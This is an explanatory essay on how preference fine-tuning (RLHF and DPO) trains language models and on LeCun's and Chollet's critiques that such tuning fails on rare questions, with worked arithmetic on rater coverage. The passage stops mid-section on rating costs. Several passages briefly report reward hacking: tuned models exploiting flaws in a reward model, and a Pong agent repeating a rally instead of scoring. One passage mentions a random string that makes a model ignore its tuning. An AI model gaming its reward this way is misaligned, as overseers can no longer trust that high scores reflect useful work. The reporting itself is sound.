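# Why language models tuned on paid raters' preferences still fail on rare questions, and whether such tuning teaches only shortcuts

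## How do paid raters' choices train a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. After its first training, a model makes a poor assistant, so companies train it further. As part of this, they pay people called raters (also labelers or annotators in research papers) to read several answers to the same question and say which they prefer. The companies then adjust the network to make answers of the preferred sort more likely. This is called preference fine-tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

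Raters can see only a small sample of the questions people ask. Whether their choices help with the rest depends on how the training works. One everyday question can illustrate the whole process.

### Origins in games and robotics

This method was developed before today's chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it with Atari games and simulated robots to teach behaviour for which nobody could write a scoring rule. For example, anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to define in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a person cannot demonstrate it with a one-legged robot's body. The researchers showed a person two video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They trained a second network to predict these choices, then used its predictions as the score for training the robot's control program.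 After 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent marks. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the robots' and game players' activity. A second network made the scheme practical by predicting what people would have preferred in the rest. Language models are trained the same way and share the method's weakness, which is that most of the training depends on guesses about behaviour that no person has looked at.

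### From predicting text to answering

Most later work builds on InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper's sample prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types) include the question "Who built the statue of liberty?"

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next piece of a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure changes the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, so that the piece that actually came next becomes a little more probable. Training on sentences about the statue that mention its sculptor, Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi, makes his name more probable in similar sentences later. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a pretrained network whose largest version has 175 billion parameters.

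A pretrained network continues text, which isn't the same as answering a question. Quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists, so a likely continuation of the statue question is another question, perhaps about the Eiffel Tower. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later training stages, makes the same point using a quiz question about capital cities.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions. People write good answers, and the model trains on them much as it trained on web text. OpenAI used 12,725 prompts for this. Its contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and only 1,430 came from customers, because few customers sent plain instructions to a model that could not yet follow them.

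The network now answers the statue question, but not always in the same way, since it draws each answer at random according to its probabilities. Suppose that four tries give these:

- Answer A states in two sentences that Bartholdi designed the statue and that Gustave Eiffel's engineers made the iron frame.
- Answer B has the same facts, buried in four paragraphs on Franco-American friendship.
- Answer C is just "Gustave Eiffel."
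- Answer D is another quiz question.

### What the raters did

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened candidates partly on how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own and how they handled sensitive requests. Among the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, the largest groups were Filipinos (22%), Bangladeshis (22%) and Americans (17%), and three quarters of respondents were under 35.

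For each prompt, a rater saw between four and nine answers. The rater gave each a mark from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as ignoring the instruction or making things up, and then ranked them all from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The 33,207 training prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers discarded ties.

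Customers typed most of these prompts (26,584) into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. The company removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered out personal information. The remaining prompts reflected ordinary use in 2021 and early 2022. About 46% asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions like the one about the statue, 11% asked for ideas, and at least 96% were in English. The raters had instructions to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

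OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluation. The training data therefore reflect the company's deliberate choice as well as the raters' own tastes.

Two raters judging the same answers agreed 72.6% of the time. In a second group, whose judgements OpenAI did not use for training, raters agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high, and they are in line with the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. Even so, raters in the first group disagreed more than a quarter of the time on everyday requests.

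### From choices to a score

The next step turns the rankings into a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. OpenAI made its own from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. To fit it, one needs a rule that connects scores with choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

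P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the difference is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

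For each pair, the training procedure computes the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the reward model scores A one point above C, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose C. The procedure adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over many thousands of pairs.

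The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer to the statue question would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score ranks an answer against others to the same question but doesn't show how good it is in absolute terms. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, shifting the scale so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. Without such a convention, the scores can look odd. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model on several public collections of comparisons. The rejected answers in one collection averaged 12.08, while the chosen answers in another averaged −4.23.

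The formula also assumes that all raters judge answers on the same scale. If half the raters prefer A for its brevity and half prefer B for its detail, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is zero, the same as if every rater had found them equally good.

In a test that divided the raters into five groups, the fitted reward models predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for raters who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of the time for raters who had not. That is roughly as well as one rater's choices predict another's, and it would be hard to do much better when raters disagree this often. However, the test tried the models on new raters using only the same general kinds of prompts.

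### Tuning against the score

From this point on, no person rates the individual answers. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and repeated these steps 256,000 times, drawing on about 31,000 customer prompts.

Left to itself, this process would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Researchers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before the tuning, the reference model, and charge for moving away from it. The tuned model should maximise

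expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer the tuned model gives, we divide the answer's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the reference model and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence, and for InstructGPT it was 0.02. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that in practice programs apply the penalty to each token, which is a word or part of a word.

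This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to good use. For each question,

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. Applied to the statue question, with invented scores and with a fifth answer E, which correctly names the Paris workshop that assembled the statue but which the reference model never gives, the solution looks like this:

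| Answer | Old probability | Score | exp(score), for β = 1 | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and short | 20% | 2 | 7.39 | 54% | 81% |
| B: correct and rambling | 30% | 1 | 2.72 | 30% | 16% |
| C: "Gustave Eiffel." | 40% | 0 | 1.00 | 15% | 3% |
| D: another quiz question | 10% | −1 | 0.37 | 1% | 0.1% |
| E: names the workshop | 0% | 4 | 54.60 | 0% | 0% |

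Tuning has made the originally most likely answer unlikely and the best of the four the most likely. A smaller β makes the shift larger. Answer E has the highest score in the table, but its probability stays at zero because tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability, and E's was zero.

Real networks seldom give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a very improbable answer is still unlikely to be rewarded, because the procedure can only reward answers that the model actually writes. In OpenAI's run, the model wrote about eight answers per prompt. An answer it would give once in a thousand tries therefore had less than a 1% chance of appearing, unless training had already made it more likely by raising the probability of similar answers. As a result, preference fine-tuning is far better at choosing among answers the model already tends to write than at adding new ones.

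Another limit matters more for rare questions. The expected reward in the objective is an average over the training prompts, so maximizing it guarantees nothing about answers to other prompts. Tuning still changes those answers, because the network uses the same parameters for every question, but only as a side effect of training on other questions. This side effect may well be helpful. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model followed some instructions in languages and on coding tasks that were rare in its tuning data.

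Tuning also made the first versions of InstructGPT worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back in during tuning largely fixed this, whereas making β a hundred times larger did not, so the released recipe has a third term for the pretraining text. On the kind of prompts InstructGPT was tuned for, raters preferred its largest version to the largest plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

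### The same objective without a reward model

Running a reward model alongside a reinforcement learning loop takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs neither. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of probabilities: an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so the common term cancels, and one can compute the training penalty from the language model and its reference copy alone. If a rater preferred A to C, training raises A's probability relative to the reference model and lowers C's, with the strongest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as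 well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. It relies on the same human choices and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so anything missing from either is also missing from DPO.

### Where comparisons sit in recent recipes

Companies go through this pipeline repeatedly, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls RLHF an ongoing process. A tuned model writes different answers from the ones that raters compared, and the old reward model may misjudge them. Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

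Developers now also train models on much besides human comparisons. The *Rufus-Air* recipe, which a team at Amazon published in September 2026, takes an open pretrained model with 106 billion parameters through eight stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, and other models wrote many of the answers in them. Six stages of reinforcement learning follow, for reasoning, programming, following instructions and using tools. Many of the rewards in these stages are verifiable, meaning that a program checks the result, for instance by running software tests. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a preference score on open-ended writing is the easiest of their rewards to game, and they wanted the model to train against it as briefly as possible.

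The team paid for no new ratings. The final stage took 75,815 prompts from a public dataset, ignored the human choices that came with them, and used a freely available reward model for scoring instead. Human preferences therefore reached the finished model only through whatever data went into that reward model. This stage raised the win rate against an older GPT-4 from 83% to 89% on a test of difficult open-ended prompts, with another language model as judge, and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team tracked during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points.

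Other teams train their models differently. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a recipe from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put RLHF directly after supervised fine-tuning because it made answers less wordy, which helped the later stages. They trained their reward model on 82,000 pairs, about 46,000 of them from public collections of human judgements and the rest built with the help of other models. They also dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the objective above is the classic form but not a universal one. Mellum 2's reinforcement learning used no raters because a program could check the answer to every prompt, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA still collects new preference data, which *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) lists among the ingredients of its RLHF stage.

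## What do the critics claim?

Raters judge a small sample of the questions people ask, and tuning changes the answers to all the others only as a side effect. Yann LeCun and François Chollet think this side effect is limited. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, explained his view on a podcast in March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, gave his in an August 2024 keynote at AGI-24, a conference in Seattle. Both were criticising language models in general, and they thought human feedback could not fix the problems that companies rely on it to fix.

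### LeCun: too many questions to cover

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman asks why models make things up. LeCun answers that a model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance of straying from the set of reasonable answers. He says developers can correct for this by fine-tuning the model on the questions people are likely to ask. Because people ask many of the same things, he says, this might cover "80% or whatever" of their questions. He gives no source for the number, and his wording suggests it is a guess.

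Tuning does not cover the long tail of rare questions. LeCun said that the training prompts are a tiny part of all possible prompts, and that a prompt unlike them will make the model "spew complete nonsense". He concluded that the system ends up as essentially a "giant lookup table" because no company can tune a model for every case.

In this argument, the 80% is a share of the questions people actually send, while the tiny part is a share of everything they could type. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, and OpenAI's raters ranked answers to 33,207 prompts. But nearly all of those 10⁹⁴ strings are gibberish that nobody would send, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often a user gets a bad answer. Fridman asked LeCun what fraction of the prompts people are likely to write would break the system. LeCun answered that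 the tail is very long but gave no figure. One of his examples was a string of random characters that makes a model ignore its tuning, which is more an attack than a question. The other was an English question with a few words swapped into another language.

LeCun also allowed that a model behaves properly on prompts similar to the ones in its training, whereas a real lookup table returns nothing for a missing entry. How often the model fails therefore depends on how similar a prompt must be. If only light rewording counts as similar, 80% coverage leaves one question in five with a poor answer. If any question that needs the same knowledge and skills counts, there may be quite few rare questions left uncovered. LeCun did not say which he meant.

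LeCun's criticism covers more than ratings. When Fridman asked why RLHF had worked so well, LeCun credited human feedback of every kind, including good answers that people write themselves. An expert's written answer is an example for one question, whereas a reward model can also score answers to questions nobody has rated. LeCun did not object to the reward model itself, but he thought it would be more efficient to use it to search for a good answer while the system is working one out than to use it only for tuning.

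### Chollet: one patch at a time

Chollet's complaint is about what happens after a failure becomes known. In his keynote, which Metacast has transcribed by machine, he recalled asking which is heavier, ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same. That is the answer to a trick question, common on the web, that compares one kilo of each, and the model gave it regardless of the numbers in the prompt. It also gave the standard answer to the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, when asked altered versions of it.

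Chollet said that by the time of the talk, developers had fixed both examples through RLHF, but only as special cases. He said companies look at past queries, pay contractors to produce new data about them and fine-tune the model again. In his account, each query then works until somebody rewords it or changes the names and numbers, so developers have to keep making new fixes. He estimated that this work occupies between 10,000 and 30,000 full-time annotators. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises this part of the talk similarly, describing the fixes as superficial, brittle and labour-intensive.

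Chollet showed no training records, so his account of how the fixes were made is an inference from the models' behavior. A model that has memorized one answer and a model that has learned to read the numbers will both get the original question right. Researchers test models with reworded questions because they can distinguish the two only by using new variants.

The complaint rests on a general hypothesis that a language model's success depends on how familiar a task is and not at all on how complex it is. Chollet's example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places (the shift) further along the alphabet. Anyone who understands the rule can use any shift, but Chollet said that models could decode only the shifts common in online examples, such as three and five.

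Even so, in the keynote Chollet placed language models somewhere between organised knowledge and models that generalise properly, rather than treating them as lookup tables. In an October 2023 passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Chollet compares a language model to a database of small programs that is "continuous and interpolative", so that a slightly different prompt gets slightly different behaviour. Such a system should get worse gradually as questions become less familiar, whereas a lookup table would fail abruptly at the edge of its data.

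### Four claims that can come apart

LeCun and Chollet run several claims together, and some could be true while others are false:

- Raters and answer writers can cover only the common questions, because the rest are too many and too expensive.
- On questions outside the covered set, the model fails while sounding as sure as ever.
- Fixing a failure with human feedback repairs that question and little else.
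- Human feedback does not teach a model to reason.

Limited coverage would do little harm if the model generalised well from the questions it was tuned on. Patches could be narrow even in a model that had learned to reason another way, such as from the automatically checked rewards that many recent training recipes use.

Neither man gave much support for the second claim. LeCun said that fluent language fools people into crediting a system with intelligence, and Chollet's steel and feathers example shows a model giving a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. Neither measured whether models' confidence drops on rare questions. LeCun defended the fourth claim mainly by arguing that a model uses the same computation on every token, however hard the question. Chollet's main argument for it was that the models of the time retrieved memorised methods and could not build new ones.

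Academic criticism of RLHF is much broader. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the problems into those with the human feedback, the reward model and the tuned model. Raters may be careless, biased or unrepresentative, and they cannot judge work that is beyond their ability. A single reward model cannot represent people who want different things, and a language model tuned against a flawed reward model learns to exploit the flaws. Many of these problems affect common questions as much as rare ones, and rating more questions would not solve them. The problem closest to LeCun's and Chollet's criticisms is that a tuned model can perform badly in use even if every reward in its training was correct. The paper classes this problem as fundamental, meaning that solving it would take something other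 than RLHF.

### Do errors pile up with length?

LeCun's point about straying from reasonable answers token by token is a separate argument, and if it were sound it would apply to long answers on any subject. Write e for the chance that a given token takes the answer off course. If this chance is the same at every token, independent of what happened before, and if nothing can bring the answer back, then an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

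(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of error, 37% of answers are still error-free after 100 tokens, but only 0.7% are after 500. Better models would only delay this drop. With a 0.1% chance of error per token, 61% of answers are still error-free after 500 tokens, but only 0.7% are after 5,000.

LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Errors in real answers tend to cluster, because a model gets most things right on a subject it has learned well and may get everything wrong on one it hasn't. If a model made no errors on nine questions out of ten and erred at 10% of tokens on the tenth, its average error rate would still be 1% per token, but 90% of its 500-token answers would be error-free, compared with 0.7% if every token had an independent 1% chance of error. Clustered errors fit LeCun's account of the long tail better than a uniform error rate does, since he expects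 models to fail on unfamiliar questions.

The other assumption is that errors are beyond repair. Fridman suggested that there might be a pull back towards the truth, since the training text is mostly true. LeCun disagreed, on the ground that the number of possible continuations is far too large for training to cover. But a model reads everything it has written so far before it produces the next token, so it can write that an earlier step was wrong and do it again. Let c be the chance, at each token after an error, that the model notices and puts things right. The chance that the answer is on course at token n is then

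c/(c + e) + e/(c + e) × (1 − c − e)ⁿ

When c is zero, this is LeCun's formula. Otherwise the second term fades away as the answer gets longer, and the chance levels off at c/(c + e). For an error chance of 1% per token:

| Chance of repair per token | On course at 100 tokens | At 500 tokens | At 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

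Real systems are far from the top row. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, December 2024) analyses o3, an OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles Chollet designed, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. In the cheaper of two runs, o3 made six attempts at each of 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen. It used 33.5 million tokens, about 56,000 per attempt, and solved 75.7% of the puzzles. If 1% of tokens contained a fatal error, an attempt's chance of avoiding one would be less than 1 in 10²⁴⁰. Even if only a third of the attempts succeeded, fatal errors could occur no more than about once in 50,000 tokens. Chollet speculated that o3 searches through many possible lines of reasoning and backtracks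 out of the bad ones.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which repair is easier to see. Several agents running on one language model write and test programs to solve a puzzle, and a refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the results. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the first test.

These puzzles come with worked examples, so any program that gets the examples wrong can be ruled out. A question about an obscure medieval charter comes with no such check. Without a source to consult, the model may have almost no chance of detecting a mistake, and the top row of the table is then more accurate. LeCun's argument therefore fails as a general law about length, but it still applies where a model cannot detect its mistakes, and rare factual questions are an obvious place to look for such cases.

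### What both men have said since

Chollet changed his mind about part of his case within four months. He had thought that models up to GPT-4o, which scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, could only "memorize, fetch, apply". He then wrote that OpenAI had fixed this fundamental limitation with o3, because the model could recombine what it knew when it met a new task. He still had reservations, because OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and even with far more computation the model failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, which people find straightforward. He also believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that experts had labelled, so it still needed human labour. In January 2025, in another passage on Willison's blog, he wrote that passing the test shows some ability to deal with the unfamiliar, but gives "rather little" indication of how much.

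Later that year, in the abstract of a talk called *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet wrote that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving "true generalization". His newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. Models did badly at first, partly because of how the testers ran them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the games even though it had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Letting the model keep its earlier reasoning, and compacting that record as it grew, tripled its score without further training. It then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

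In September 2026 the next OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 62.7% under the organisers' standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for human-level AI. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a special setup, and that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

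Chollet's 2024 claim that language models cannot solve simple but unfamiliar problems is therefore out of date, at least for puzzles like his. Contractors cannot have corrected the models' answers to hidden puzzles one at a time. The scores don't test his complaint about narrow patches, however, because they don't measure what happens when a company uses human feedback to fix a bad answer to an ordinary question.

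LeCun has changed his position less. He has left Meta, now chairs AMI Labs, and says he devotes all his efforts to a different kind of AI, so he has a stake in the argument. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, he returns to the long tail, this time criticizing supervised fine-tuning on experts' answers. He says this becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows, and that outside the range covered, a system that had looked brilliant suddenly seems not to know something basic. The three limitations of language models he lists in the conversation do not include compounding errors.

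LeCun makes a large exception for systems that produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He says that these are "no longer pure LLMs", though he considers their way of searching very primitive. This exception makes his position harder to refute, since a success by such a system doesn't count against it, but it also means his criticism applies with less force to the systems that now do best on unfamiliar problems. He accepts that a computer can check the answer when it is a program or a mathematical proof, but says that more often a person still has to judge which answers were good.

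## How much of what people ask can raters cover, and at what price?

LeCun guessed that tuning could cover 80% of the questions people ask. Checking such a figure requires comparing what people ask with what raters see. Companies and universities have published much about both since 2023, but they nearly always sort questions into broad categories, and the breadth of those categories greatly affects the estimated coverage.

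### What people ask chatbots

The largest study, OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. A language model sorted the messages so that no researcher had to read them. By the end of the period, practical guidance made up about 29% of use, and writing and looking up information made up 24% each. Over the whole period, 10.2% of messages were for tutoring, 4.2% for programming, 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% for games and role play.

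People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 0.4% of its traffic was roughly 10 million messages a day. Counting its full traffic, ChatGPT received as many messages in 1.1 seconds as OpenAI had prompts for training InstructGPT's reward model.

The mix also changes quickly. Writing fell from 36% of use to 24% within a year, and looking up information rose from 14% to 24%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts requests to make, find or analyse images and other media at 7.8% of messages, and at more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Raters who compare only written answers can't help much with a request for a picture. Some questions are common for only a few days. In its June report on the use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

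The mix of requests also differs between services. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT, without an account, if they agreed to have their conversations published. They collected about a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 62% were requests for general assistance or creative writing, and only 6% were requests for facts. On Claude's website, computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in February 2026, according to Anthropic's March report (2026).

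Only some of these differences come from the categories. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) applies one list of topics to a later, larger version of WildChat and to Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, creative writing and editing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations but 3.5% of Copilot's. *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five platforms, reports that people bring each service the requests they think it handles well. Its automatic sorting matched the researchers' own labels on 82 of 100 test messages, so the smaller shares in all such studies are best treated as rough.

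Languages are easier to count than topics. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common of these languages. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had increased their share the most since 2023.

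Many languages hardly appear in research collections. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million conversations from a site where people try out different models, contains more than 150 languages. Zhao and colleagues list 65 for the same collection, though for WildChat they counted only languages with more than 100 prompts. English accounts for 78% of the turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 53% in WildChat.

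### What raters see

At least 96% of InstructGPT's prompts were in English, and later collections were not much more multilingual for some years. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares eight earlier general-purpose collections, of which only Open Assistant has prompts in other languages. It also describes the prompts in the first collections as simple and not very varied, because the models of the time could not do much.

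The best-known collections differ greatly in size and in who did the judging. The figures below come from Wang and colleagues, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023) and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), which lists the parts of a training mix called RLHFlow.

| Collection | Size | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | over 1,000,000 | paid raters |
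| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | 115,396 | crowd workers |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 93,301 | Reddit users |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | about 6,400 raters, many of them specialists |
| HelpSteer | 37,120 | about 200 raters in the United States |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | three to five raters per comparison |

The RLHFlow mix has about 796,000 samples, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements for at least 45% of them. A large preference dataset therefore may not record what many people preferred.

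HelpSteer3-Preference is the most deliberate attempt among these at wider coverage. NVIDIA researchers took prompts from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered. They sampled by topic, difficulty and language so that the most common kinds of prompt would not dominate. Seventeen models generated the answers. General questions make up 46% of the dataset, programming 22%, science and mathematics 12%, and languages other than English 20%.

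Even this collection has little data where use is growing. Its multilingual part has 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages. Chinese makes up 30% of them, while Spanish has about 810, Portuguese 450 and Indonesian 170. There are none in Arabic, the third most common language after English on ChatGPT, or in Uzbek, Kazakh or Burmese. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's attempt to fill the gap for French with a public site that collects prompts and preferences.

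Collections built on real prompts come closer to matching the subjects people ask about. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives WildChat's requests a diversity score of 0.865, compared with 0.848 for HelpSteer2, which drew on ShareGPT, and 0.751 for HH-RLHF. Zhao and colleagues mapped 10,000 opening prompts from each of several collections by similarity of meaning and found that WildChat covered nearly all the areas the others did, plus some they lacked.

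Part of the difference is intentional. NVIDIA's team removed prompts that were obscene, illegal or otherwise unsafe. In WildChat, automatic filters flagged about 10% of user messages, mostly for sexual content. A company may want its model to refuse many such messages, but it still has to teach it how to refuse.

### The arithmetic of the tail

None of these comparisons gives the share of questions that raters have covered. To find it, we need the chance that the next question will be of a kind no rater has seen. While breaking German codes in the Second World War, the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a simple way to estimate that chance.

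Suppose that a certain kind of question has probability p of being the next one asked. The chance that it is absent from a sample of n questions and then comes up is

p(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that it appears exactly once in the sample is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the first expression. Adding up over all kinds, we get the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next question is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

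If 300 kinds of question turn up exactly once in a sample of 1,000 questions, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about 30%. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist.

How much raters can cover depends on what counts as a kind of question. Anthropic matches conversations with tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. Almost all the tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in an earlier sample. If each task counts as a kind, the chance of meeting a new kind is close to zero, and raters could cover practically everything. But a fixed catalogue has a limited number of entries, so new kinds must eventually run out, and the entries are broad. Even one of Anthropic's narrower groups includes the financial analysis of any specific company. A model might analyze Apple well but make up the accounts of a small Slovenian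 shipping firm.

Even when requests are grouped into broad categories, some categories are rare. The ten most common tasks made up only 19% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) sorts real conversations into just 36 topics, whose shares range from 9.0% for travel to 0.1% for fiction and fan fiction.

At the other extreme, if every new sequence of words counts as a new kind of request, the supply of new kinds hardly ever runs out. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models and measured how often a familiar pair of tokens in fresh text was followed by a token that had never followed it in the training text. This share fell roughly as the pair's count to the power −0.23, so a pair 100 times as common was still about a third as likely to be followed by a new token. Yu and colleagues connect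 this pattern with Good–Turing estimation. The result doesn't directly measure how often people ask new kinds of questions, since they use most new word sequences to ask for familiar things, but it shows how slowly novelty can decline as data accumulate.

The kinds that matter for LeCun's argument lie somewhere in between, where two questions differ if answering them takes different knowledge or skill. For an illustration, suppose that there are a billion such kinds and that they follow Zipf's law, which the linguist George Zipf made famous through word counts. With an exponent of 1, the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. The K most common kinds then cover a share of use of about

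(ln K + 0.577) / (ln 1,000,000,000 + 0.577)

The denominator comes to 21.3. About 24,000 kinds of question account for half of all questions asked, 14 million account for 80%, and 120 million account for 90%. The remaining 10% of questions are spread over about 880 million kinds. Each tenfold increase in the number of kinds covered adds about 11 percentage points of coverage, whatever the starting point.

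These figures assume that the company knows the most common kinds and rates them first. A random sample does worse, because it includes repeats and misses many fairly common kinds. A random sample of 33,207 questions, the size of InstructGPT's set, would contain kinds that make up about 40% of use. Around 20,000 of the questions would be the only one of their kind in the sample, so by the Good–Turing estimate there is a 60% chance that the next question is of a new kind. A million random questions would raise coverage to 56%, and reaching 80% would take about 170 million. ChatGPT receives that many messages in under two hours, so OpenAI would have less trouble finding the questions than getting people to judge the answers.

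This estimate treats each kind of question separately, so a rating on an answer about the Statue of Liberty would not help with the Eiffel Tower. It therefore shows what coverage would cost if LeCun were entirely right and the model were purely a lookup table. Real models do better, though experiments have to measure by how much.

### What one comparison costs

Published prices per comparison run from 10 cents to about $8. Most of the difference comes from how long the texts are, how many people judge them and what the price includes.

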